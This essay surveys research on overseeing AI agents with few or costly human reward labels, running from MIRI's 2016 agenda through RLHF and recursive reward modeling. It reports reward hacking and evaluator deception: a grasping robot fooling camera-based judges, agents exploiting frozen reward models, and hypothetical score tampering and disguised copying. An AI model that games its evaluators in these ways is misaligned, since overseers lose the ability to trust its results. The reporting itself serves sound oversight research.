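In July 2016, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had worked mainly on mathematical theories of reasoning and decision-making, published its own list of problems for machine learning. MIRI announced in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half its time on the new agenda. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) described eight topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* and credited conversations with Christiano for some of them.

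One topic is *inductive ambiguity identification*, which means noticing when the training data don't settle the answer and asking a person only then. Taylor and colleagues retold an old story, which they called a parable, about a neural network that the US army trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all those of American tanks from a cloudy one, so it had learned to measure brightness. A better system would notice that it had never seen an American tank in sunshine and ask about one, and the answer would rule out brightness.

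They saw promise in a method called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far. It answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks a person. In the simplest case there are H hypotheses, each gives a definite answer, and one is always right. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner asks at most H − 1 questions and never gives a wrong answer. With 1,000 hypotheses and three hours per question, that is at most about 3,000 hours of human time, however many decisions the system makes.

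The KWIK guarantee is much stronger than the one for counterfactual oversight, which covers only average loss. Taylor and colleagues wanted systems that make no significant mistakes after a certain period. But the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses is right, and efficient versions of KWIK existed only for small sets of hypotheses or simple linear rules. One variant doesn't assume that a hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If that number doubled with each dimension, 30 dimensions would take about a billion labels.

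A KWIK learner must also wait for its answer. The robot can put an unclaimed phone in a drawer in the meantime, but a program that decides whether to interrupt a call has no such option. Amodei and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in their section on safe exploration. An agent that checks risky actions with a person has to judge which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits.

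Taylor and colleagues treated recognising an underdetermined reward as part of ambiguity identification, whereas Amodei and colleagues separated scalable oversight from the problem of unfamiliar situations. Taylor and colleagues considered the underlying technical challenge the same, and they were right about the decision to ask about the phone. But semi-supervised reinforcement learning also requires learning from unlabelled episodes, which a learner may fail to do even if it is excellent at spotting ambiguity.

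MIRI's chart of the two agendas instead loosely pairs scalable oversight with *informed oversight*, where feedback may be easy to get but the work is hard to judge. A program that writes novels could copy a book and disguise the copying, and a reader much cleverer than the program might not notice. Taylor and colleagues discussed Christiano's suggestion that the system produce a report along with each action, such as a list of the works a story borrows from. They did not know what the report should contain when nobody has anticipated the kind of misbehavior.

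Their agenda also includes the aim of counterfactual oversight, which is to do what a trusted person would have done with time to think, under the heading of human imitation. Their version learns from a collection of the person's past answers instead of a random sample of live decisions. Researchers who read only *Concrete Problems* would have seen Christiano's method for using few labels but not his work on what the labels should be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) later drew on both lists.

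### The list and real accidents

The cleaning robot was fictional. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) complained that few researchers had checked such lists of problems against real disasters. They matched three of the five problems with real cases. For scalable oversight, they chose a system that recommended cancer treatments and was based on IBM's Watson. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas had spent $62 million on the system over five years.

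Privacy laws kept patients' records out of Watson, so it learned from medical guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe also described a new cancer drug that regulators approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. In their account, doctors revised their guidelines after the approval, but Watson would not change its recommendations based on four cases. They wrote that the project closed without any doctor trusting the tool on real patients. They dated the approval to 2018 but cited a 2017 article for the end of the project, so the drug can't explain the closure.

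Watson only partly fits the category of scalable oversight. Raji and Dobbe stretched the category to include risks that are merely rare and objectives that are merely vague, whereas Amodei and colleagues had meant an objective that people can evaluate but that takes a lot of effort to evaluate. Watson's guidelines and articles were proxies, but its developers had no patient records to check them against, and a method for learning from few labels still needs some. The four lung cancer patients are a better example, though their case is a reason for research on learning from little data.

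A case that Raji and Dobbe filed under safe exploration is more damaging to sparse oversight. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behaviour after the fact, but federal investigators found that they rarely did, and blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Counterfactual oversight also relies on occasional review after the fact, and its mathematics assumes that somebody really examines the chosen cases. Because the labels are also the training data, it should be easy to spot a shortage, such as only 12 labels arriving for 100 randomly selected decisions. But counting labels would not reveal reviewers who approve all 100 without looking.

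Raji and Dobbe's broader complaint was that the list measures safety by what designers intend and ignores everyone else whom a system affects. Amodei and colleagues had partly answered this in their introduction, where they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness and policy and explained that they were addressing a different class of problem. In their section on side effects, they also wrote that an agent should avoid harming other people's interests. In Section 5, however, "the user" does the careful evaluation, and the lost phone may belong to someone else. Dobbe (2025) returned to the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to an international report on AI safety.

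Raji and Dobbe also pointed out that companies often pay people poorly to label large amounts of data, some of it graphic. Methods that need fewer labels would reduce this work, though employers could still pay badly for the rest.

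## Did agents learn from few reward labels when it was tried?

In most published tests, agents learned well from few reward labels. But the tests ran in simulation, and a program that already knew the reward replaced the human evaluator. The researchers also changed the 2016 designs, which limits what the results imply about Christiano's proposal.

### Labels in the easy settings only

Seven months after Christiano's essay, Finn, Yu and colleagues published *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They described their algorithm as the first practical one for semi-supervised reinforcement learning that works with large neural networks.

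Christiano's agent might see its reward on any episode, whereas theirs sees it on every attempt in a few training environments and never in the rest. A robot that learns under supervision in a laboratory and then works alone in people's homes is in this position, because however much it practises in the laboratory, it gets no labels for the harder conditions outside. In one test, a simulated cheetah-like robot saw its reward when it tried to jump a 0.2-metre wall but not when it tried a 0.5-metre wall.

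The algorithm first trains an ordinary agent in the labelled environments and records its attempts. It assumes that a trained agent produces an attempt τ with probability

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attempt whose reward is higher by 3 is then about 20 times as likely, so the recorded attempts are evidence about the reward. Next, an agent practises in the unlabelled environments, and the program fits a reward model that scores the recorded attempts highly compared with the new ones. The agent trains on that model and makes fresh attempts, and the cycle repeats. Working out a reward from behavior in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

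| Task | Labelled attempts | Unlabelled attempts | Success, labelled environments only | Success, new method | Success, true reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer around an obstacle | 250 | 300 | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reach with a two-jointed arm | 200 | 900 | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Same, finding the target by camera | 250 | 1,300 | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jump a wall | 600 | 1,400 | 56% | 79% | 86% |

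The new method beat the agent that trained only in the labelled environments on all four tasks. Finn and colleagues also tried the most direct candidate on Christiano's list, an estimator fitted to the labelled rewards. Agents trained with it succeeded 73% of the time at jumping the wall, but only 29% of the time on the obstacle task and 60% on the simpler arm task. On those two tasks, using the estimator was worse than ignoring the unlabelled attempts. An estimator fitted only to low obstacles may be wrong about tall ones, and there are no labels for tall obstacles to correct it.

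The last column was meant to show the best achievable result, but its score on the obstacle task is the second lowest of the four methods. Finn and colleagues explained that the true reward isn't always the easiest one to learn from when practice is short. They repeated most of the tasks only three times, so chance may also have affected the result. Labels covered between 16% and 45% of the attempts, more than the 10% Christiano suggested for the first experiments. The results therefore show that unlabelled practice can extend a skill to new conditions, but they give little evidence of how few labels an agent needs.

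### What a look at the reward is worth

Active learning is easier to study on a bandit with two levers. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) used one lever that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and another that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2. The agent receives all its rewards whether or not it sees them, but it loses 0.5 each time it chooses to see one. For simplicity, suppose it knows the two probabilities but not which lever has which.

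Without a look, each pull earns 0.5 on average. With one look, the agent keeps the lever if it paid and switches if it didn't. It then has the better lever with probability 0.8, so each later pull earns

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

on average. The look adds 0.18 to every later pull, so it repays its price only if at least three pulls remain.

Suppose lever A gave a reward on that first look, and the agent is considering a second look at A. If A gives a reward again, the agent keeps it. If it doesn't, the agent has seen one success and one failure, both levers seem equally good, and it may as well keep A. Neither result gives it a reason to switch, so the second look is worth nothing by itself, however many pulls remain. Its value comes from the 32% chance of a failure, which would make a third look worth taking. An agent that considers the second and third looks together should take the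 second if at least 14 pulls remain after the first. An agent that evaluates one look at a time will stop after the first and have a 20% chance of using the worse lever for the rest of the game.

Schulze and Evans gave a medical trial as a practical example. The two treatments cost little, but having doctors evaluate the outcome costs £5,000 per patient, and after 200 patients the treatments look almost equally good. Suppose one treatment is worth £10 more per patient than the other, but nobody knows which. Knowing would gain £5 per patient on average, so even if one more evaluation could settle the question, it would take 1,000 future patients to recover the cost.

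Krueger and colleagues had pointed out that standard exploration rules can't determine when the agent should accept a penalty to see its reward. In *Thompson sampling*, for example, the agent draws one plausible version of the world from its beliefs and acts as if that version were true. That gives it no reason to accept the penalty, so it never learns anything.

Krueger and colleagues tested their rule for when to stop asking for rewards in games of 10,000 pulls, with a penalty of 2 or 50 each time the agent observed a reward. The rule never quite beat the other methods, but it handled both penalties, while two methods that ignored the penalty sometimes did poorly. They also ran several methods for 4,096 episodes in small environments. In one, a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end, an agent that never observed the reward did remarkably well when the penalty was high. They warned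 that their experiments weren't a rigorous evaluation.

Schulze and Evans had their agent simulate 200,000 possible futures before each decision. An existing planner adapted to the task almost never looked at a reward in a game of 30 pulls. Its simulated agent didn't use what it learned from looking, so looking seemed pointless. Their version lets the simulated agent learn during the simulation. In games of more than 15 pulls, it earned about as much as an ideal player who always pulls the better lever and gives up reward for three looks. Over 40 pulls, that ideal player would average 30.5, compared with 20 for random pulling.

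On 25 randomly generated environments, each with five situations and three actions, the new planner averaged 60.2 points. A simple rule that observes each action's reward only the first few times averaged 55.7. In a larger environment with 50 episodes, the simple rule scored 42.9 out of a possible 50 and the planner scored 32.9, because the planner's simulations covered too little of the much larger set of possible futures. The simple rule may have done well partly because no reward in these tests was much noisier than another. When noise varies widely, some actions need to be observed many more times than others, and a rule that observes every action the same number of times observes the others more than necessary.

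### Labels on a few per cent of recorded attempts

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) trained agents that had no control over their labels and never practised the tasks themselves. The agents learned from camera images in about 8,000 recorded episodes per task, in which a simulated robot arm tried to put an object in a box, insert one object into another, slide something or stack a banana.

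The researchers compared two kinds of label. One marks a whole episode as a success, and they used 181 to 371 of these per task, covering about 2% to 5% of the episodes. The other marks whether the task is complete at each moment of an episode, and they labelled only 16 to 47 episodes this way, or 0.2% to 0.6%. With either kind, agents trained on the best reward models scored close to agents trained on the true reward. An agent that imitated the labelled successes reached between one third and two thirds of that score.

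Their methods train the reward model with a reward of zero for every unlabelled episode, although some of those episodes succeeded. The agent learns from the reward model's scores rather than these zeros, and the model can still score an unlabelled success fairly highly because it resembles the labelled ones. Konyushkova and colleagues also tried giving the zeros directly to the agent as its rewards. That worked well for putting an object in the box, but did worse than imitation on two other tasks.

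The label counts leave out 59 to 101 further episodes per task, which the researchers annotated to choose between reward models. Including these raises the total for the insertion task from 16 annotated episodes to 117, which is still only about 1.5% of the recording. The labelled episodes were all successes, so somebody must know which episodes succeeded before choosing them. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. Theirs stays close to the recorded actions, so it tolerates errors in the reward model. When they trained a different algorithm on a learned reward, it failed almost completely.

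*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trains agents from comparisons, in which a teacher watches two short clips of behavior and picks the better one. It first trains a reward model on the teacher's choices. It then has the model predict the teacher's choice for ten times as many unlabelled pairs, and trains it further on these predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, keeping only those the model is at least 99% sure of, or 99.9% on some tasks. SURF also makes extra examples by trimming the clips, on the assumption that the teacher's choice would stay the same.

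On a task in which a robot arm opens a window, the new method needed only 400 comparisons to match an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, the method it built on, needed 2,500. With equal numbers of comparisons, the new method did better than PEBBLE on all six robot-arm tasks and matched the agent trained on the true reward on four of them.

A model that trains on its own confident predictions can also become more certain of its mistakes. Labeling randomly chosen examples, as in Christiano's February 2016 essay, would eventually expose those mistakes. Park and colleagues instead asked their teacher about pairs on which several copies of the model disagreed. If all the copies share a mistake, the teacher is unlikely to see the pairs that would reveal it. The method still worked well in their tests, where the rewards were simple enough to learn from a few hundred comparisons.

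### Rewards that depend on a monitor

Krueger's agents could always see a reward if they paid. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, wanted to cover cases where seeing the reward also depends on circumstances. A household robot may learn that it has spilled water only if its owner is at home or it is near a working sensor. Their framework therefore adds a *monitor*, a second process with its own situations, actions and rewards. At each step the agent acts on both the environment and the monitor, and it tries to maximize

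Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᴱₜ + rᴹₜ),

where rᴱ is the reward from the environment and rᴹ is the reward from the monitor. The agent always sees rᴹ. In place of rᴱ, it sees whatever the monitor shows, which may be nothing. A fixed price for looking is a negative rᴹ, so Krueger's problem becomes a special case.

Parisi and colleagues wrote that an agent should not learn to escape criticism by avoiding monitoring or damaging the sensors. They said it should try uncertain actions when its owner is around, act cautiously otherwise, and eventually learn to judge its own work.

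*Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes how an agent can fail to learn even when most rewards are visible. A maze contains a small coin and a large coin, and the agent can see what a coin is worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are as valuable as possible and takes the small one because it is closer. Pressing the button looks like a waste, so the agent never does it and never discovers its mistake or finds the best route.

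Parisi and colleagues proved that an agent can learn the best policy in such problems by keeping a table of estimated rewards. The proof assumes that the agent can visit every situation an unlimited number of times, that each reward has some chance of being visible, and that any reward the monitor shows is true. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) drops the second assumption and aims for the best outcome the agent can guarantee when some rewards can never be seen. Its algorithm learned faster than earlier ones on more than four dozen test problems.

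The latest work in this line, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaces the table with a neural network. Mohammedalamen and Bowling wrote it for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. Their robot moves around a 10-by-10 grid with eight plants, earning 1 point for watering a dry plant and losing 1 for watering a wet one. The network learns from the rewards the robot sees and estimates the rest.

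In some versions of the task, the robot did nearly as well as possible even though the theory for the tabular case classifies the problem as unsolvable. Treating hidden rewards as zero, or skipping the moments when they were hidden, could lead to worse behavior. But the network could also apply what it had learned to cases where it didn't hold, as a robot might if it saw people approve of watering ferns and then overwatered cacti.

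Their remedy is to train several reward models, sample N of them, and choose actions by the average of the k lowest predictions. Suppose eight of ten models predict +1 for watering a cactus and two predict −1. The average over all ten is 0.6, so an ordinary agent waters it. With k = 2 the average is −1, so the cautious agent leaves it alone. This helps only when the models disagree, and models trained on the same ferns may make the same prediction about the cactus.

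### What the 2016 experiments became

Christiano's first proposed experiment would have hidden the reward on a random 90% of the episodes in a simple control task. The five studies by Finn, Krueger, Schulze, Konyushkova and Park and their colleagues all placed their labels differently, on easy environments, on rewards the agent accepted a penalty to see, on known successes, or on pairs of clips on which the reward models disagreed. In the last stage of the proposal, a person supplies the labels. The closest anyone came to carrying out that stage was in 2017, when researchers trained agents on human comparisons.

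None of the five included the game in which an agent can alter its displayed score. The monitor framework could include such a game, since the monitor decides what number the agent sees, and Parisi and colleagues wanted the framework to cover imperfect rewards. But their proof and the 2026 experiments both assume that the displayed reward is true, which is false in the altered-score game. So neither can be used to predict whether an agent would learn to distrust the display or to change it.

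The labels in these studies were also free and contained no mistakes, because both Park and colleagues and Konyushkova and colleagues derived them from the true reward. Park and colleagues used a script that always picks the clip with more true reward. They wrote that a human teacher would be ideal but would make it hard to evaluate the method quickly and quantitatively. Real teachers get tired, change their minds and misread clips. Park and colleagues noted that noisy feedback can significantly degrade this kind of learning, which is why they discard uncertain pseudo-labels. But they can't filter out a person's mistakes this way, because the model has no better source to check them against. A human expert did rate the grasps in Daniel and colleagues' 2014 experiment, but that experiment had only three trials.

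The scripts also judge tasks that a person could judge in seconds. Park and colleagues estimated that 100 to 1,000 comparisons would take a few minutes of human time. If each comparison took three hours, 400 would take 1,200 hours and PEBBLE's 2,500 would take 7,500, so the saving would matter far more. But the saving is less likely to carry over to such long tasks. A clip of a robot walking probably keeps its ranking when someone trims half a second from it, but trimming a party plan may remove the page that says the venue has no kitchen, which could change the plan's ranking.

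An agent also cannot fool a script that reads the positions of objects directly from the simulator. An agent that learned to place a box so that it only looked upright on camera would get no credit from the script, but could do very well with a human judge who sees only the video.

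## What changed when agents were trained on human comparisons in 2017?

In June 2017, Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents that never saw a reward from their environment. The agents learned the goal only from people who watched pairs of short video clips of the agents' behavior and picked the better one.

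### From two clips to a reward

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the reward predicted by a neural network, the reward model. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behavior and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the clips can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair. The program keeps refitting the reward model to the comparisons. As the reward model changes, the agent's behavior changes too, which supplies new clips to compare.

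The reward model predicts a number for every step of a clip, but people never supply such numbers. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person's chance of preferring a clip grows exponentially with the clip's total reward. If S₁ and S₂ are the predicted totals for the two clips, then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these penalties, so the choices given the lowest probability change it most. Elo ratings in chess similarly turn a difference in points into a probability of winning.

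The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and the program rescales the predictions before the agent trains on them. The formula also makes the model too confident when the totals are far apart, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71 and keeps every prediction at or below 0.95.

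"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the robot tasks, fitting the model to comparisons also worked much better than fitting it to exact scores. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### Half a per cent of the game

The researchers used eight simulated robot tasks, such as hopping, swimming and balancing a pendulum, and seven Atari games. To remove other clues to the goal, they covered the score on the Atari screen with a black box and hid the end of each episode, because an episode that stops when the robot falls reveals that falling matters.

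Contractors who didn't know how the algorithm worked did most of the judging, at three to five seconds per comparison. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a script that always picked the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested this may be because the learned reward gives credit earlier, for behavior that usually leads to reward.

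The Atari results were more mixed. With the script's comparisons, agents matched or nearly matched training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, but not in Space Invaders and Breakout. Agents trained on human comparisons often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer comparisons from the script. With 5,500 human comparisons, the Qbert agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, that the system failed to work at all in a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout. In the driving game Enduro, human comparisons worked better than the true reward. An agent rarely overtakes a car by chance, but the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each human-labelled result comes from a single run, so small differences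 between people and the script mean little.

An Atari agent trained for 50 million steps. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they judged 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience. In the abstract of the conference version, Christiano and colleagues put the share at about 0.1%, and Leike and colleagues also used that figure, which would fit a run with 1,000 comparisons.

The researchers also taught behaviors for which no reward function existed, judging the clips themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot had accumulated about 70 hours of experience by then. The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes of video, about 1% of that experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for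 backflips by hand, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and that 5,000 labels would cost $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. This holds for labels that take seconds, but not for evaluations that take hours.

### Random clips and continual labels

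The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. One part was a form of active learning, in which the program kept three reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the three models disagreed most. When the researchers chose clips at random instead, the agents did better on some tasks. They called their selection rule a crude approximation and said that the program should ideally choose questions by their value of information, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) chose their clips at random, and reported in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that selection by disagreement did no better and slowed the program down.

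Christiano's guarantee for counterfactual oversight requires random selection. These results suggest that random selection loses little, at least when common behavior determines the score, but not that it would find rare failures. The guarantee also doesn't apply to the 2017 method, because that method uses comparisons, which don't measure average loss. A person who prefers one clip to another may dislike both.

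Removing continual labelling did far more damage. When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. Its reward model was trained only on clips of an untrained player. As the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged. Leike and colleagues explained that the reward model can then predict too much reward and encourage strange behavior.

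Christiano had argued for continued sampling partly because the world may change after training. In Pong only the agent changed, but old labels still became unreliable. Krueger and colleagues' best strategy for a bandit was to ask for feedback at first and then stop for good. That strategy doesn't carry over to Pong, because an agent learning the game keeps discovering new things to do.

Labelling didn't have to continue at the same rate, however. On Atari, people compared 500 pairs before training began. After T steps of training, the labelling rate was roughly proportional to

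5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000).

The labeling rate halves by 5 million steps and falls to one eleventh of its initial value by 50 million. On this schedule, training for ten times as long would take less than twice as many labels. Christiano had wanted this kind of scaling in 2015, but the researchers didn't test whether so few late labels would be enough in a run that long.

### What the method kept from 2016 and what it dropped

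As in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, people judged a small share of the agent's behavior, and the agent learned from the rest through predicted rewards. Like Christiano's step-by-step estimator, the reward model predicted each step's reward from judgements about longer stretches of play.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* dropped the slow, careful evaluation. Its instructions told contractors to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to consider only events they saw in the clip. Before judging clips of an Atari game, they had to play it for five minutes. A judgement made in a few seconds about 1.7 seconds of play is very close to the ground truth when the question is whether a ship exploded. A judgement that quick about a party plan would be like the ten-second glance that the 2016 proposals treated as a proxy.

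The method had no way to correct a mistaken quick judgement. In one of OpenAI's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object fooled the evaluators by putting its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Continual labelling doesn't fix this, because people who see the trick again will approve it again. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the evaluators judge depth, but somebody had to notice the trick first. Carefully inspecting a few grasps and using the results to correct the quick judgements, as in Christiano's February 2016 essay, could have exposed the trick during training.

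The hierarchy of proxies was also gone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had proposed that an Atari agent could use the score on the screen as a proxy, but the score was now blacked out. Human comparisons were the agent's only evidence about its goal, and nothing taught it when they were reliable.

### Agents that exploited a finished reward model

Ibarz and colleagues first trained each agent to imitate an expert game tester, then trained it on up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps. People or a script judged less than 1% of each agent's experience. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine Atari games, and starting with imitation typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. Agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, because an agent acting at random hardly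 ever does anything worth preferring.

Most of the comparisons came from a script that knew the true score. When contractors supplied them, the agents did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which mattered little except in Montezuma's Revenge. They also taught goals that differed slightly from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball and get an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score, and the agent became passive.

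Comparisons also don't show how much better one outcome is than another. A person who sees a clip worth 10 points and a clip worth 11 gives the same answer as a person who sees 10 and 100. This contributed to the poor result in Seaquest, where a submarine can shoot enemies or earn much more by bringing divers to the surface. Agents trained on comparisons scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for agents trained on the true reward.

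To test the reward models, Ibarz and colleagues froze the model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. An accurate model should have made learning easier, because the new agent would have had it from the start. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

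This is stronger evidence for continual labelling than the Pong result, because these models had learned from the full 6,800 comparisons and had already trained a successful agent. They rated that agent's behavior accurately, but the new agent found other behavior that they overrated. When labelling continued during training, the researchers saw only temporary drops in performance, because new comparisons soon lowered the ratings of the bad behavior. But most of those corrections came from the script, which an agent can't fool the way it might fool a person.

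The researchers also tried to use the unjudged frames to improve the reward model, as Christiano had suggested in 2016. They applied a leading semi-supervised method from image recognition, which made training less stable and gave little improvement. They speculated that rewards may not change smoothly with the picture. For example, two nearly identical frames of Pong can show a ball about to be returned and a ball just missed. Park and colleagues got better results in 2022 with pseudo-labels on simulated robot arms, so the failure may have been specific to this method or to Atari.

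In an appendix, Ibarz and colleagues compared their agents with agents that saw the true reward at every step, and the agents that saw the true reward did better in seven of the nine games. The researchers pointed out that it would be fairer to show those agents the reward at only 1% of steps. They said the agents would then perform very poorly, but reported no results. Such a test would have been close to Christiano's first proposed experiment, with the true reward in place of comparisons.

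### Feedback as a budget

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the 2017 method into a research plan for DeepMind. Leike, Krueger, Everitt and their coauthors described the scalable oversight problem of 2016 as a narrower version of their own problem of getting agents to do what their users intend.

The plan lists the amount of feedback first among five challenges. With unlimited labels of the right kind, a large enough model could learn the correct reward by memorising it. Whether people can make the model accurate enough within a realistic budget depends on how well it generalises from the labels it has.

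The authors gave reasons for both optimism and pessimism. An agent that is effective in the real world may already have learned concepts such as fairness and what other people believe, in which case the user would need only a few labels to connect the reward to those concepts. But an agent that doesn't generalise as people do may solve tasks in surprising ways, and more labels of the same kind may not prevent that. The plan includes no experiment to decide between these views.

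Some remedies for other problems would use up the same budget. Users could search for cases that trick the reward model and label them, but the authors warned that this might require an impractical number of labels. They also considered labelling existing material, and estimated that annotating every film over 40 minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost about $50 million, at ten hours of work per hour of film and $10 per hour of work.

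For tasks that people can't easily judge, the plan is to use *recursive reward modeling*. The user first trains an agent A₁ on a simple task with ordinary reward modeling. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a more capable agent A₂, which helps with A₃, and so on. A helper can summarise the work, check a detail, or solve part of the problem. In one of the paper's examples, the final agent writes fantasy novels, and its helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop.

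Suppose reading and comparing two novels takes 20 hours. A thousand comparisons would then take 20,000 hours, or ten person-years. If the helpers cut each comparison to an hour, the total would fall to 1,000 hours plus the time to train the helpers. The 2016 proposals were meant to work with few slow evaluations, whereas this scheme is meant to make each evaluation quicker.

The plan saves effort only if the helpers' work is much easier to judge than the novel. A person can check corrections to one page in a few minutes. But to check a summary of the whole plot, someone has to read the book, unless another helper has already summarised each chapter and somebody has checked those summaries. Each helper's task therefore has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The plan also assumes that evaluating an outcome is usually easier than producing it.

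The user also has to divide the evaluation so that the parts cover everything. If no helper checks whether the novel copies another book, for example, the agent may learn to copy. Mistakes may also accumulate. If each level misleads the next in 5% of cases and nothing corrects the errors, about 23% of judgements could be affected after five levels. The authors hoped that training could reduce such errors, for example by teaching agents to look for them. A later survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), adds that people would need tools for inspecting both the reward model and the agent, to prevent deceptive or disastrous behavior.

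### Christiano's account in 2023

The 2017 paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but none of Christiano's essays. Christiano (2023) drew the connection himself in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, dated 25 January 2023. He defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the current name for this family of methods, and traced it to an essay he had written in 2015.

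By his account, most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI systems on expensive human evaluations, so they weren't interested in the harder problems that would remain if it worked, such as how to judge the consequences of an action. He wanted to remove that objection. He considered using only scripted feedback, which would have shown that the number of labels was manageable, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

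Christiano also wrote that much of the earlier alignment research is necessary only if RLHF needs a prohibitive number of labels. The 2017 results made that need less likely for judgements that take seconds, but didn't settle the question for judgements that take hours. He still described learning a reward from an expensive overseer as an ingredient of more ambitious schemes, including recursive reward modeling.

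Christiano's critics argued that by making AI systems more useful and profitable, RLHF had brought dangerous ones closer. Christiano replied that other researchers would have developed it anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. One reader strongly disagreed and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success, which the reader thought had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought that a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect, but neither could test the claim directly.

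He was more troubled by the objection that researchers could have waited. Early RLHF was supposed to lead quickly to methods in which AI systems help people judge difficult work, but those methods did not work well with the language models of the time. He had expected them to start working with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need.

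## How much human feedback do reward models for language models use?

The first reward models for language models learned from tens of thousands of human judgements each. OpenAI collected 60,000 for one project in 2019 and about 65,000 for another in 2020, compared with 5,500 for an Atari game in 2017. For a language model, an episode is one response. The model receives a *prompt*, such as a news article to summarise, writes the response word by word, and gets a single reward at the end.

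### Sixty thousand choices and a habit of copying

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. In two of the tasks, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four continuations, so they read each passage only once to compare four options.

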